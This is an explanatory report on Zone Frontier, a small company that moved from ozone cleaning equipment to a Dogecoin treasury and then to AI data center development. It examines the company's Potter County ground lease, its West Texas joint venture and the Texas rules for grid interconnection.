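# Zone Frontier's Texas land agreement and its planned AI data centers

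## What is Zone Frontier, and how did a cleaning-products company come to develop data centers?

Zone Frontier Inc. is a small American company that plans to build data centers for artificial intelligence companies. Its shares trade on the NYSE American exchange under the symbol ZONE. In November 2026, reports said it had a substantial land agreement in Texas. Stock Analysis' *Zone Frontier Inc. (ZONE)* lists the company's announcements in order, and the Texas land deal among them dates from between September 22 and October 19. That deal is a long-term ground lease on more than 4,000 acres in Potter County, with an option to buy.

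Two years before it signed the lease, Zone Frontier sold cleaning equipment. In between, it held several hundred million units of the cryptocurrency Dogecoin. It had not finished any data centers when it signed the lease, and its market capitalization was roughly $25 million in November 2026.

Almost everything publicly known about Zone Frontier's plans comes from the company itself, through press releases and filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. The most useful filings are the Form 8-Ks, which a listed company has to submit within days of an important event such as a large contract or a change of chief executive. They include exact dates, sums and names that press releases tend to leave out, and Zone Frontier's 8-Ks and press releases do not always match.

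### Ozone and water

Zone Frontier was called CleanCore Solutions until September 2026. The company, based in Omaha, Nebraska, developed and sold equipment that dissolves ozone in water, for janitors, factories and households. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. The third atom comes loose easily, which makes ozonated water a strong disinfectant for a short time, until the ozone turns back into ordinary oxygen. CleanCore's equipment delivered the gas in extremely small bubbles, and the company marketed the ozonated water as a cheaper, more sustainable substitute for conventional cleaning products.

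CleanCore went public in 2024. According to Renaissance Capital, a research firm that follows new share listings, the company first planned to raise up to $8 million by selling 1.5 million shares. It then cut the offer to 1 million shares at $4 to $6 each. It eventually sold 1.3 million shares at $4, raising about $5 million.

The new shareholders had bought into a business with annual sales of about $2 million. The results below are for fiscal years ending on June 30 and come from Equibles' *ZONE · Zone Frontier Inc. · Financials*, which compiles figures from the SEC filings.

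| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.60 million | $2.07 million | $3.41 million |
| Gross margin | 49.6% | 47.6% | 37.8% |
| Operating loss | $1.95 million | $6.39 million | $57.98 million |
| Net loss | $2.28 million | $6.74 million | $174.16 million |

CleanCore's revenue more than doubled in two years, but its gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of the goods, fell by almost twelve percentage points. In each of the three years, the company's loss exceeded its revenue. The fiscal 2026 loss was far larger than the others, and very little of it came from the ozone business.

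### The Dogecoin treasury

In September 2025 CleanCore added a second business much larger than its first. It became a treasury company, a listed company that raises money to buy a cryptocurrency so that stock-market investors can bet on the coin without holding it. CleanCore Solutions (2025) announced on September 5 that it had closed a $175,000,420 private placement, a sale of securities to selected investors rather than to the public. The institutional and cryptocurrency investors it named as backers were MOZAYYX, Pantera, GSR, FalconX, Borderless and Mythos.

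House of Doge, the corporate arm of the Dogecoin Foundation, sponsored the scheme. Its chief executive, Marco Margiotta, joined CleanCore as chief investment officer. Alex Spiro, a trial lawyer whose clients include Elon Musk, became chairman of the board and has held that post since.

According to CleanCore Solutions' *Amended Current Report (Form 8-K/A)* (2025), investors paid $148.7 million in cash and $26.3 million in cryptocurrency for pre-funded warrants at $1 each. Each warrant gave its holder the right to take one share later for a nominal $0.0001. The filing caps early conversions at 2,773,858 shares, or 19.99% of the Class B shares then outstanding, so CleanCore had about 13.9 million Class B shares when it sold rights to 175 million more. Once the investors converted, the existing shareholders would own about 7% of the Class B shares. This fall in existing shareholders' portion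 of a company when it issues new shares is called dilution. CleanCore's shareholders were later diluted again.

After fees and expenses, CleanCore kept about $164.3 million. It reserved up to $1.1 million for old debts and $4.4 million for working capital, which left roughly $158.8 million for Dogecoin. The amended filing corrected the net proceeds of $123.7 million that CleanCore had reported three days earlier, which left out the cryptocurrency and some money that investors had paid directly to the company.

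CleanCore hired Dogecoin Ventures, a subsidiary of House of Doge, to manage the coins, with the investment firm 21Shares as adviser. Their combined fee was 2% a year on the first $1 billion. On $158.8 million, that is about $3.2 million a year, more than the cleaning business's total sales in fiscal 2025. Margiotta held a senior post at CleanCore while running the group that collected most of the fee. The contract with Dogecoin Ventures ran for ten years. Dogecoin Ventures and 21Shares could each leave after the first year on 90 days' notice, but CleanCore could end the arrangement only for cause.

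The arrangement lasted six months. CleanCore Solutions' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on March 10, states that the company agreed to hand over 70 million Dogecoin to get out. Dogecoin Ventures received 61.25 million and 21Shares received 8.75 million, the same seven-to-one ratio in which they had shared the fee. Margiotta resigned and received $500,000 in cash.

CleanCore unwound the rest of the strategy over the following months. *CleanCore sells 463 million DOGE and raises $100 million* (2026), a short August 24 news summary from Whale Alert, a service that tracks large cryptocurrency transactions, reports that the company sold 463 million Dogecoin for $33.4 million. That is an average of 7.2 cents a coin, and the proceeds equal about a fifth of what CleanCore had earmarked for Dogecoin less than a year before.

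This probably explains much of the $174 million loss. About $58 million was an operating loss. The other $116 million arose outside the company's operations, and the fall in the value of the coins is by far the most likely cause. The investors of September 2025 had, in effect, funded a large bet on one cryptocurrency, and the money recovered from it was small compared with the cost of building data centers.

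### The 70 million coins missing from the accounts

The exit from the management contract was followed by a problem with CleanCore's accounts. On May 11, 2026, the company filed its accounts for the quarter that ended on March 31. A week later its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, concluded that investors should no longer rely on those accounts and that the company would have to restate, or correct and reissue, them.

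CleanCore Solutions' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of May 18 explains that the mistake occurred because nobody had entered the transfer of the 70 million Dogecoin in the accounting system. A routine check should have caught the omission, but staff compared an internal worksheet with an internal ledger that did not change when coins left the company's wallets, and they did not check any independent source. CleanCore therefore reported coins it no longer owned and understated its administrative expenses and net loss. The filing gives no dollar figure for the error, but at the average price of the later sale, 70 million coins would sell for about $5 million.

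CleanCore had described the transfer in a public filing on March 10, two months before it published accounts that left it out. One of the remedies suggests that the accounting department may not have known about a cancelled contract. It required someone to certify at the end of each month that the department knew of every cancelled contract involving assets. The company also promised to check its records against the custodian's statements, with time-stamped proof of the balances, and to have a second person review any transfer of digital assets above $100,000.

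Management classed the failure as a material weakness, the regulatory term for a gap in controls serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts. The control over Dogecoin balances matters little now, because the coins are mostly gone and the company builds data centers. It is more worrying that the company signed a contract with large financial consequences and did not record them in its books, because a developer regularly signs such contracts with landowners, utilities, builders and lenders.

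### Tyler Hassen and the turn to data centers

The accounts containing the error came out under a new chief executive. CleanCore Solutions' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of March 20 states that Clayton Adams, who had run the cleaning company, resigned on March 16 and that the board appointed Tyler Hassen the same day. Hassen signed that filing as chief executive, but the press release announcing his appointment is dated June 8, twelve weeks after the board appointed him.

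An SEC filing, also dated June 8, clears up most of the confusion. In it, CleanCore Solutions (2026) described Hassen as already the chief executive and reported his new appointment to the board of directors. The press release combined the two appointments, so a reader who saw only the release would date his tenure as chief executive three months too late, after the Dogecoin accounting error instead of before it.

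Hassen was 43 when he was appointed. He studied at Princeton and worked in the energy investment banking group at Morgan Stanley. From 2008 to January 2025 he worked at Basin Holdings, a group of companies that make oilfield and industrial equipment. He was its chief financial officer from 2013 to 2016, then ran Wenzel Downhole Tools, a supplier of drilling equipment, and later headed Basin Energy and Basin Industries. From January to November 2025 he served at the Department of the Interior under Secretary Doug Burgum, as senior adviser and as acting assistant secretary for policy, management and budget. He then founded Stable Crest Holdings, an investment firm in Houston.

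The June press release describes Hassen as a former chief executive of Basin Holdings, but the March filing lists him as chief financial officer there and as chief executive of its subsidiaries Wenzel Downhole Tools, Basin Energy and Basin Industries. The filing is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and gives years for each post.

His contract provides a $500,000 salary, a target bonus of the same amount, and restricted stock equal to about 3% of the company. He will also receive a $250,000 signing bonus if the company completes a financing that meets the contract's conditions. Adams received $500,000 for giving up his employment agreement and stayed on as a director and general manager. Together with the payment to Margiotta, this brought the cash paid for two departures in one month to $1 million, nearly half of the cleaning business's fiscal 2025 revenue.

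In the June 8 release, CleanCore Solutions (2026) also announced that it would leave both cleaning products and Dogecoin to build infrastructure for AI. It justified its choice of Hassen by citing his knowledge of industrial operations, permits and partnerships from the energy industry and government. That experience is relevant because power and permits hold up many data centers, but it doesn't include building or running one. The company was frank about this in the list of risks at the end of the release, which includes the "highly speculative and uncertain nature" of the new business, the company's lack of operating history in it, and its reliance on partners for its first projects. The list also includes a going-concern warning, a formal statement of substantial doubt that a company can pay its debts over the next year.

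On June 8, CleanCore had a letter of intent for one data center in the Midwest. The letter set out preliminary terms and did not bind either side. Over the summer, the company closed a transaction with a partner, HST Technologies, for a planned 200-megawatt campus in West Texas, and signed a ten-year contract with the chip company Cerebras for a campus in Minnesota. In August it sold $100 million of new shares and warrants.

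### A new name, and the end of the cleaning business

On August 14, 2026, CleanCore Solutions (2026) announced that it intended to become Zone Frontier Inc., and it completed the change on September 1. The new name came from the company's stock symbol, ZONE, which stayed the same. CleanCore had used the symbol since its days as a cleaning company, presumably as a play on "ozone". The company issued the June release from Omaha and the August releases from Houston.

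In October, Zone Frontier sold the cleaning business, along with the subsidiary CleanCore Global, to Sanzonate Holdings. In its summary of the deal, listed on Stock Analysis, the company values the sale at $3.35 million and describes that sum as secured. This normally means that the buyer still owes the money and has pledged collateral, so the figure probably represents money owed rather than cash received. It is close to one year's revenue from the business. The company also expects the sale to end about $3 million a year in cash losses, and says it has kept a share in any future success.

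The buyer shares a name with one of the company's creditors. In April 2025 CleanCore Global, an Irish company, gave Sanzonate Europe a promissory note for $800,000, due in two years at 10% simple interest. Equibles shows notes payable of exactly that amount still in the accounts on June 30, 2026. The shared name suggests that the business went to people who already knew it well, which is fairly common when a small, loss-making company is sold. If the parties were connected, the price is a less reliable guide to what an outsider would have paid.

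With the sale, Zone Frontier gave up the business that had brought in its revenue. The company expects its first income from the Minnesota campus in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, it is only a developer. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Zone Frontier Inc* lists its leaders as Spiro, non-executive chairman; Hassen, chief executive; and Travis Buchanan, president.

### What a data center developer does

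A data center developer is more like a commercial landlord than a technology company, and it doesn't need to own any AI chips. It finds land, obtains electricity and permits for it, signs up a tenant, raises the money, constructs the building and then collects rent, usually for ten years or more.

Land is the easiest of these to get. A developer first needs site control, a legal right to use the land through ownership, a lease or an option to buy. A data center does not need very much land. The Texas developer Giga Energy is putting a 60-megawatt AI data center on roughly 30 acres in Hunt County (Bacudo, 2026, *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*). A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and the industry measures data centers in megawatts rather than floor space. Zone Frontier's lease in Potter County covers more than 130 times that area. That leaves room for a very large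 campus, or for power plants beside it, but the acreage does not show how much computing the site will hold.

Electricity is much harder to secure. Connecting a user of this size to the grid, known as interconnection, requires studies of how the new load would affect the network, agreements with the utility, and equipment such as substations and transformers. Any of these can take longer than constructing the building. The developer also needs permits from local and state authorities, and neighbors may object. Bacudo notes that officials and residents in Hunt County have been arguing about how large data centers affect power networks, water supplies and public infrastructure.

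The developer also needs a tenant, because most of the money depends on having one. A data center costs far more than a small developer has, so the developer borrows, often through project-level debt, which is secured against one project and repaid from its income. A lender will want to see that income under contract before it lends. A tenant wants to know when the power will arrive and whether the developer can afford to finish. The power company may ask for deposits before it orders equipment. Each party would like the others to commit first, so much of a developer's skill lies in getting them all to sign at about the same time. This is easier for a company with cash and a record of finished buildings than for a newcomer. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026), a survey of deals from December 2, also identifies access to power, commitments from customers, and financing as decisive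 in the current market.

Giga's project is a good example of the whole sequence when it works. Giga is developing the campus and will own and operate it. An unnamed American AI cloud company has signed a ten-year lease worth $1 billion, which averages $100 million a year, or about $139 a month for each kilowatt of the 60 MW. Construction started in July 2026, about four months before the news of the lease, and Giga expects the building to be ready in spring 2027. The rent must also cover construction, interest and operating costs, so Giga's profit will be much less than $1 billion. Zone Frontier, by contrast, plans to start building on its Potter County land only after it has found a tenant. This is the cautious course, and it means that its lease on the land does not by itself lead to construction.

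The contract for such a project may be a plain lease of a building or a colocation agreement, in which a tenant installs its own computers and the building's owner supplies the space, power and cooling. Zone Frontier's contract with Cerebras is a colocation agreement. This arrangement matters a lot for a small company because the tenant buys the chips, which can cost more than the building, and bears the risk that they go out of date. The owner still has to keep the power and cooling running at all hours, and in many such contracts it owes the tenant compensation when it fails to do so.

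A site's size can be given as utility power or critical IT load, and announcements do not always make clear which is being used. Utility power is the total electricity the site may draw from the grid. Critical IT load is the part that reaches the computers, and it is usually what the tenant pays for. The rest goes to cooling, losses in transformers and backup batteries, and other uses such as lighting. For its Minnesota campus, Zone Frontier gives about 55 MW of utility power and 40 MW of critical IT load, so roughly 27% of the supply earns no rent directly.

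The same arithmetic applies to the larger figures for a developer's planned projects. Zone Frontier has described its West Texas campus as a 200-megawatt (MW) site that could grow beyond 500 MW. If 200 MW is the power supplied by the utility, and the Texas buildings need the same share of it for cooling and losses as those in Minnesota, about 145 MW would be left to rent out.

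## What did Zone Frontier agree to in Texas?

Zone Frontier has announced two agreements in Texas. In July 2026 it took a stake of more than 95% in a planned campus in West Texas, with HST Technologies as its partner. In the fall it announced a lease on more than 4,000 acres in Potter County, which contains part of Amarillo, in the Texas Panhandle. The November reports of a land agreement most likely refer to this lease, because Stock Analysis lists no later land announcement.

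### The Potter County lease

The Potter County agreement is a ground lease, a long-term rental of land on which the tenant constructs its own buildings. When a ground lease ends, the buildings usually go to the landlord. Zone Frontier's lease has an initial term of 30 years, and the company could keep whatever it builds by using its option to buy.

Zone Frontier owes base rent on each part of the site only once construction starts there, according to the company's summary on Stock Analysis. If it started building on 100 acres for a tenant, for example, it would owe base rent on those 100 acres but not on the other 3,900.

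A company with little cash can hold land cheaply this way, though perhaps not for free. Tenants with ground leases commonly pay property taxes and insurance on top of base rent, the fixed part of their payments. A landlord who ties up more than six square miles without regular rent may also want a signing fee, a minimum yearly payment, or the right to take the land back if nobody has built on it by a certain date.

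The summary doesn't give the landlord's name, the rent, the option price, any deposit or the conditions of the lease. If the parties fixed the option price in 2026, Zone Frontier would gain from any rise in the land's value once power lines and tenants arrived. If the price is instead the market value on the day of purchase, the option only guarantees that the company can buy. There is no closing date because a lease involves no sale unless the company uses the option.

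The summary doesn't mention electricity, and a land lease doesn't normally include a power supply, so Zone Frontier would need its own. Fermi America, which is developing a campus in neighboring Carson County, leased about 5,769 acres under Texas Tech University System's *Ground Lease Agreement* (2025). Converge Digest reports that Fermi America made a separate agreement with the utility Southwestern Public Service for up to 200 MW of grid power.

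Fermi's lease also has sections on the condition of the land, its permitted uses, the landlord's right to enter and the groundwater. Groundwater in Texas generally belongs to the landowner, so a tenant that wants to drill wells for cooling needs permission in the lease. The oil and gas beneath a ranch may belong to someone else, and Texas law gives that owner a right to use the surface to reach them. Developers therefore often ask mineral owners to waive this right before construction. Any of these points could make part of a 4,000-acre site hard to build on.

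Texas data centers vary widely in how much land they use per megawatt. Giga Energy's project in Hunt County has 2 MW an acre. Kemsley and Semerad, in *LDS Church joins the tech gold rush, leasing some of its ranchland*, report that the developer Aetheris plans a 96 MW data center and a 180 MW gas plant in Cottle County, in the Panhandle, on a site that could grow to 4,252 acres. At that size, the site would have about 0.02 MW of data center an acre. On 4,000 acres, Giga's ratio would give 8,000 MW and Aetheris's about 90 MW.

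Aetheris's first phase needs only 729 acres, which leaves most of its land for later growth. Zone Frontier may have leased extra land for the same reason. Ranchland costs little compared with a data center, especially if rent starts only when construction does.

### Buying land, holding an option, and leasing

Developers tend to say they have "secured" a site whether they have bought it, leased it or paid for an option on it. These contracts give them different rights, and some are much easier to get out of than others.

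A purchase contract commits both sides to a sale. In a Texas land contract published by Fort Bend County (2024), on a standard state form, the buyer pays a fee for the right to cancel and puts down a deposit called earnest money. The buyer can cancel for any reason within an agreed number of days, losing the fee but getting the earnest money back. Under a newer version of the form from the Texas Real Estate Commission, which regulates the state's real estate brokers, the fee counts toward the price if the sale goes ahead.

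After the cancellation period ends, a buyer who backs out for a reason the contract doesn't allow can lose the earnest money, and the seller may be able to ask a court to enforce the sale. At closing, the buyer pays the rest of the price and becomes the owner. Buyers of large industrial sites usually negotiate their own contracts, with months to study the power supply and the ground before the earnest money is at risk, but the steps are much the same.

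A purchase option binds only the landowner. The developer pays for the right to buy the land before a deadline, at an agreed price or one set by an agreed formula. In the meantime, it can apply for power and permits and look for a tenant. If those efforts fail, it lets the option expire and loses the option fee. If they succeed, it gives notice, pays the price and takes ownership. Until then, it does not own the land and often has no right to build on it.

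A lease lets the developer use the land for a fixed period without owning it. It can be the hardest of these contracts to leave, because the tenant normally owes rent for the whole term. Tenants who leave early usually use a termination right in the lease, settle with the landlord, or find a new tenant to take over.

Zone Frontier's lease works somewhat like an option until construction begins, since the company pays no base rent and keeps the land off the market. After that, it owes rent on the part it is developing whether or not the data center earns anything. Signing a tenant before construction protects it from paying rent on an empty site. It isn't clear whether Zone Frontier or the landlord can end the lease early.

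A bank that lends against a building on leased land wants the lease to last well beyond the loan, because otherwise the building could pass to the landlord before the borrower has repaid. A thirty-year lease could easily cover a ten-year customer contract like the one with Cerebras.

### How the lease compares with other Texas deals

CleanSpark, a bitcoin mining company that is moving into AI data centers, made a stronger deal than Zone Frontier's in Brazoria County, south of Houston. Its 447 acres came with a transmission agreement for 300 MW, which covers the high-voltage connection for a user of that size. The site is about a ninth the size of Zone Frontier's, but a prospective tenant could learn how much power to expect there, which matters far more to the tenant than spare acreage.

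PowerBridge, a developer of power and data center sites, has a weaker claim to its land than Zone Frontier. w.media's *LandBridge and PowerBridge sign lease agreement for digital campus in West Texas* (2026) describes an option to lease about 3,400 acres in Reeves County from LandBridge, a large landowner. PowerBridge can continue site work and apply for permits, but it must still exercise the option to lease the land. CommercialSearch's *PowerBridge Eyes 2 GW Data Center Campus* calls the same deal a long-term lease agreement in one sentence and an option to lease in another. A reader who saw only the headline or first sentence of either report could easily think PowerBridge had already leased the land.

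PowerBridge proposes to build power plants with up to 2 gigawatts (2,000 MW) of capacity on its campus, which is near Waha, a major natural gas hub. It has not yet built them, so it is also well behind CleanSpark on power supply.

Buyers will pay a lot for land that already has power. The Energy Mag's *Big Digital, 10NetZero Acquire Texas AI Data Center Site for $10 Million* (2026) reports on a purchase of about 30 acres with 17 MW in operation. The price comes to roughly $333,000 an acre, or $590,000 a megawatt. It includes buildings, but ordinary rural land in Texas costs a small fraction as much per acre, so most of the value must lie in the power and what is already on the site. Even with power in place, the partners still have to complete engineering and site planning and find customers.

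| Developer | Land | Right to the land | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone Frontier | More than 4,000 acres, Potter County | Lease with an option to buy | None mentioned in the company's summary |
| CleanSpark | 447 acres, Brazoria County | Purchase | 300 MW transmission agreement |
| PowerBridge | About 3,400 acres, Reeves County | Option to lease | Up to 2,000 MW of planned generation |
| Big Digital and 10NetZero | About 30 acres | Completed purchase | 17 MW operating |

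Zone Frontier has the most land on this list, and its lease is a firmer right than PowerBridge's option. But it has the least to offer a tenant that wants to install computers soon.

### The July transaction with HST Technologies

Zone Frontier announced a West Texas campus on July 9. The company has to fund an initial 200 MW by 2029, with $100 million due by the first quarter of 2027. The campus could grow beyond 500 MW by 2030.

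The first payment of $100 million is about four times Zone Frontier's market capitalization in November. Spread over 200 MW, it comes to $500,000 a megawatt. Giga's tenant will pay an average of about $1.7 million a megawatt in rent each year, and a building that rents for that much costs far more than $500,000 a megawatt. Zone Frontier would therefore have to raise much larger sums after the first payment.

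HST appears to be a small software company that helps developers find sites. VECKTA's *HST* describes a marketplace that matches suppliers of clean electricity with large users, particularly data centers. The marketplace lists sites that HST has already checked, using criteria such as the local community's attitude and whether power could be available within 30 months. Thirty months from July 2026 is January 2029, which is at least consistent with the campus's schedule.

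Elemental Excelerator, which supports climate technology firms, has a profile of what is probably the same HST. According to the profile, the company was founded in 2012, has 11 to 50 employees, and makes software that clean-energy developers use to assess and build projects. Wellfound, a startup recruitment site, lists the founders as Santanov Chaudhuri, who previously worked at Goldman Sachs and the investment firm Davidson Kempner, and Rudy Roy, who worked at the solar company eSolar. This background would help in choosing a site and planning its power, but it doesn't suggest that HST could pay for a 200 MW data center. That fits with Zone Frontier taking nearly all of the ownership and the duty to fund the project.

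Zone Frontier may receive less than 95% of the profit because HST also gets a "promote", an extra share of the profit for the partner who finds or organizes a project. A promote usually applies only after the investors have recovered their money and earned an agreed minimum return.

Suppose, for example, that one partner puts $95 million into a project and the other puts in $5 million. Their contract gives the smaller partner a promote of 20% of any profit above the first $20 million. They later sell the project for $160 million after repaying all debts.

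| Invented example, in millions of dollars | Total | Larger partner | Smaller partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original investment returned | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| First $20 million of profit | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Promote on the next $40 million | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Remaining profit | 32 | 30.4 | 1.6 |
| Total received | 160 | 144.4 | 15.6 |

The larger partner owns 95% of the project but receives about 82% of the $60 million profit. If the partners sold for only $110 million, the profit wouldn't reach the threshold and the larger partner would get its full 95%. HST's actual percentage and threshold could be quite different.

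A promote rewards the organizer if a project is very profitable but exposes it to little of the loss if the project fails. Zone Frontier, as the main funder, would bear most of that loss, so it will have to judge for itself whether the site is good enough.

The ownership figure doesn't establish who controls the campus either. In the $10 million purchase described above, Big Digital is the sole manager until 10NetZero repays a loan, after which 10NetZero takes over. Until then, some major decisions need both partners' approval. Joint venture agreements also often penalize a partner that misses a funding deadline, for instance by reducing its stake. Such a provision would make missing the first-quarter deadline much more serious for Zone Frontier than missing a target in a press release.

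### One Texas campus or two?

It is unclear whether the Potter County land is for the July campus. Zone Frontier doesn't connect the two agreements in its summaries. It doesn't mention HST or 200 MW in the lease summary, and in the July summary it places the campus only in "West Texas". That name sometimes includes the Panhandle, so the campus could be in Potter County.

The company's shareholder update at the time of the October reverse split refers to a "Texas Project", in the singular. This is a small hint that the company plans a single campus, but the phrase could also mean the newer of two projects, so it doesn't settle the question.

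How much Zone Frontier has taken on depends on whether both agreements concern the same campus. If they do, the lease gives the July project a site, and the company has only one Texas site to supply with power. But its cautious plan to wait for a tenant would then be hard to reconcile with the funding deadline. The $100 million is due by the first quarter of 2027, and unless the July contract ties the payment to finding a tenant, the company could owe the money before it has any reason to start construction.

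If there are two campuses, Zone Frontier can leave the Potter County land idle at little cost while it works on the first. But it would eventually need a second power supply and a second set of tenants, and the lease wouldn't show that it controlled the land for the July project. A company of this size would be better off with one campus on a clear schedule.

### The share price on November 11

Zone Frontier's shares rose 21% on November 11. The lease is a weak explanation for the rise, because investors normally react to important news within days, and the company had announced the lease at least three weeks earlier and had since mentioned its Texas project in the shareholder update. A November report could still have brought the lease to the attention of people who had missed the earlier announcement.

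The shares were also moving sharply in both directions. They fell 14.9% to $3.08 on November 6, according to Equibles. A 17.5% rise would undo that fall, so much of the gain five days later may have been a rebound. On another day after the reverse split, the price fell as low as $2.96, from a close of $3.55 the day before.

Such swings are common in very small companies. Zone Frontier had only 8.5 million shares after its 1-for-60 reverse split. On November 6 investors traded about 665,000 of them, worth roughly $2 million at the closing price, and a few buyers can move the price when so little stock trades. At the company's value that day, a 21% rise adds about $5.5 million, which is small compared with the $100 million it needs for West Texas.

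## Can a new Texas campus get power and permits?

A new 200 MW campus on the main Texas grid will probably not get power before 2028, and a developer that missed the July 2026 application deadlines should expect to wait until about 2030. Environmental permits normally take less time. But the state stopped issuing them to data centers for about eight weeks in the fall of 2026, and the incoming governor has promised another halt.

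The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state, but not Amarillo. Amarillo's utility, Southwestern Public Service, belongs to the Southwest Power Pool, a separate grid that extends north across the Great Plains. Zone Frontier's Potter County land is therefore probably outside ERCOT's rules for new customers, although ERCOT has some high-voltage lines in the Panhandle that carry wind power south. The campus the company announced in July could be on either grid, because "West Texas" covers parts of both.

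### From bare land to first power

In ERCOT's territory, a developer first asks the local utility for a connection, stating how much power it wants and how quickly its demand will grow, for instance 50 MW in the first year and 200 MW by the third. *Around the Grid* (Bull, Cottrell and colleagues, 2026), a presentation by lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, suggests spending about 90 days on this stage. By the end, the developer should know which substation and lines the site needs, who will pay for them, and whether to continue. The lawyers say their most valuable advice may be to walk away early from a site with unresolved power problems.

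The developer then signs a preliminary contract with the utility, proves that it controls the land, pays for studies and puts up financial security, which is cash or a bank guarantee. The developer can lose some of this security by dropping out. Bull and colleagues say the security is $50,000 a megawatt in some cases, which would be $10 million for 200 MW.

ERCOT next studies what the new demand would do to the network. It used to study each large project separately, but one project's results could go out of date as soon as another signed up nearby. In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission, the state's electricity regulator, approved rules for studying projects in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. According to *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* (Webb, 2026), projects in Batch Zero will share the grid's existing capacity, while later ones may have to wait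 years for new transmission lines.

A project in the batch may not get all the power it requested at once. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state legislators by ERCOT's chief executive, describes a separate allowance for each project in each year from 2028 to 2032. For example, a developer that asked for 200 MW might get 60 MW in 2028 and the rest in 2031.

Batch Zero closed to new projects in July 2026. In an August presentation to the commission, ERCOT (2026) listed July 10 and July 24 as the deadlines for developers' documents. It also said it did not plan to advance 21 requests from developers who wanted to join without the required earlier study. Applications for the next batch are expected in summer 2027, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026).

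After the study, the developer signs an interconnection agreement with the utility. An April 2026 draft of the rules from ERCOT (2026) allowed about 30 days for this, and the utility Oncor asked for 60. The utility then builds or upgrades the lines. The site also needs a substation to lower the voltage. Finally, ERCOT checks that the grid will stay stable with the new customer and approves energization, which is when the site first takes power.

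| Stage | Approximate time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Utility request and early checks | 3 months | Seyfarth Shaw's suggested schedule |
| Batch study | 9 months | Batch Zero, July 2026 to April 2027 |
| Interconnection agreement | 1 to 2 months | ERCOT's draft and Oncor's request |
| Equipment, substation and local lines | 18 months or more | ERCOT's definition of slow-to-arrive equipment |
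| Final stability study | 5 to 8 months, usually during construction | ERCOT's calendar for 2026 and 2027 |

At this pace, a developer that applied in July 2027 would get its results around April 2028, sign an agreement by June and take its first power at the end of 2029. It could save some time by ordering transformers before signing, at the risk of owning expensive equipment for a site with no electricity. If the area needed a new long-distance transmission line, the wait could be years longer. Even nine months for the results may be optimistic, because ERCOT has warned that it doesn't yet know whether it can finish the Batch Zero study by its deadline of April 9, 2027.

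### What Senate Bill 6 requires

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to make large electricity users pay more of their own connection costs and to help planners tell serious projects from speculative ones. The law applies to sites of 75 MW or more, and the commission can lower that threshold. The commission proposed detailed rules in March 2026 and was still working on large-load rules in August, but the criteria for Batch Zero already include many of the same tests.

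Each developer must pay at least $100,000 for the first study. It must also disclose any "substantially similar" request it has made elsewhere, according to Foley & Lardner, another law firm. A developer that doesn't know where it will get power first has good reason to request the same 200 MW in five places. Without disclosure, planners would count 1,000 MW of new demand and might plan power lines for all of it.

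The security makes such requests more expensive. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* reports that, under the proposed rule, a developer that withdrew would lose 80% of its remaining security, or up to $8 million on a $10 million deposit. A developer that stayed would get a full refund after five years of operation. The penalty for Batch Zero may be smaller, since Webb reports that regulators reduced the nonrefundable fees when they approved its rules.

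In return, a House version of the bill published by the Texas Legislature protects the developer by requiring a utility to keep a project's capacity available once the utility has approved the project and received a qualifying payment.

Developers have to show that they control the site, and ERCOT accepts a deed, a lease, a purchase contract or an option as evidence. Zone Frontier's lease would therefore meet this requirement. To get a place in Batch Zero, a project also needs a qualifying study and a technical model of how its equipment behaves on the grid. ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models by August and found only about 18% acceptable the first time.

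The most advanced projects can qualify as "base load", which ERCOT treats as committed demand when it calculates how much capacity is left for others. Some routes to this status require binding contracts with a builder and the customer that will use the power. Zone Frontier plans to build in Potter County only after it has a tenant, so it couldn't use those routes yet, even if the site were on ERCOT's grid.

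Senate Bill 6 also requires large users that connect on or after January 1, 2026 to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency, according to the Compute Law Blog. A company training an AI model can save its progress and resume later, but a company using a model to answer customers' questions can't easily stop. The owner of a colocation building may need enough backup generators to keep such a tenant running, or a contract that excuses the owner from compensating the tenant for these cuts.

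Starting small avoids some of these requirements. ERCOT counts sites of at least 25 MW but less than 75 MW as "medium loads", which connect through their utility without joining Batch Zero. In April 2026 there were 157 medium data center and cryptocurrency projects, averaging about 56 MW. Giga Energy's project in Hunt County may be one of them if its 60 MW is the total it will draw from the grid. But a developer can't reach 200 MW this way by adding small buildings, because the proposed rule would also cover any site that expands to 75 MW, as Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* explains.

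### Why developers will not build most of the projects in the queue

In August 2026, ERCOT was considering requests from large users for more than 474 gigawatts (GW) of power, up from 63 GW in December 2024. The August total is more than five times the highest demand ever recorded on ERCOT's grid, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), and data centers account for about 90% of it.

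Very little of this demand has been approved to connect yet, and even less is operating. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a third-party tally of ERCOT's figures, shows about 410 GW of requests in March 2026. ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW (2.2%) for energization, and 3,883 MW (less than 1%) was operating. Much of the queue is too recent to have reached either stage, so these percentages don't measure how many projects fail. ERCOT's first sorting of the requests, in July, is more useful for that.

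| Status on July 28, 2026 | Projects | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for Batch Zero as base load | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible for a yearly allowance | 127 | 114 GW |
| Excluded, no technical model | 47 | 20 GW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

These figures come from Vegas and add up to slightly more than the governor's total. More than half of the demand did not qualify. The roughly 205 GW that did is still more than twice the grid's record demand, and building power plants and transmission lines on that scale would take far longer than the six years to 2032.

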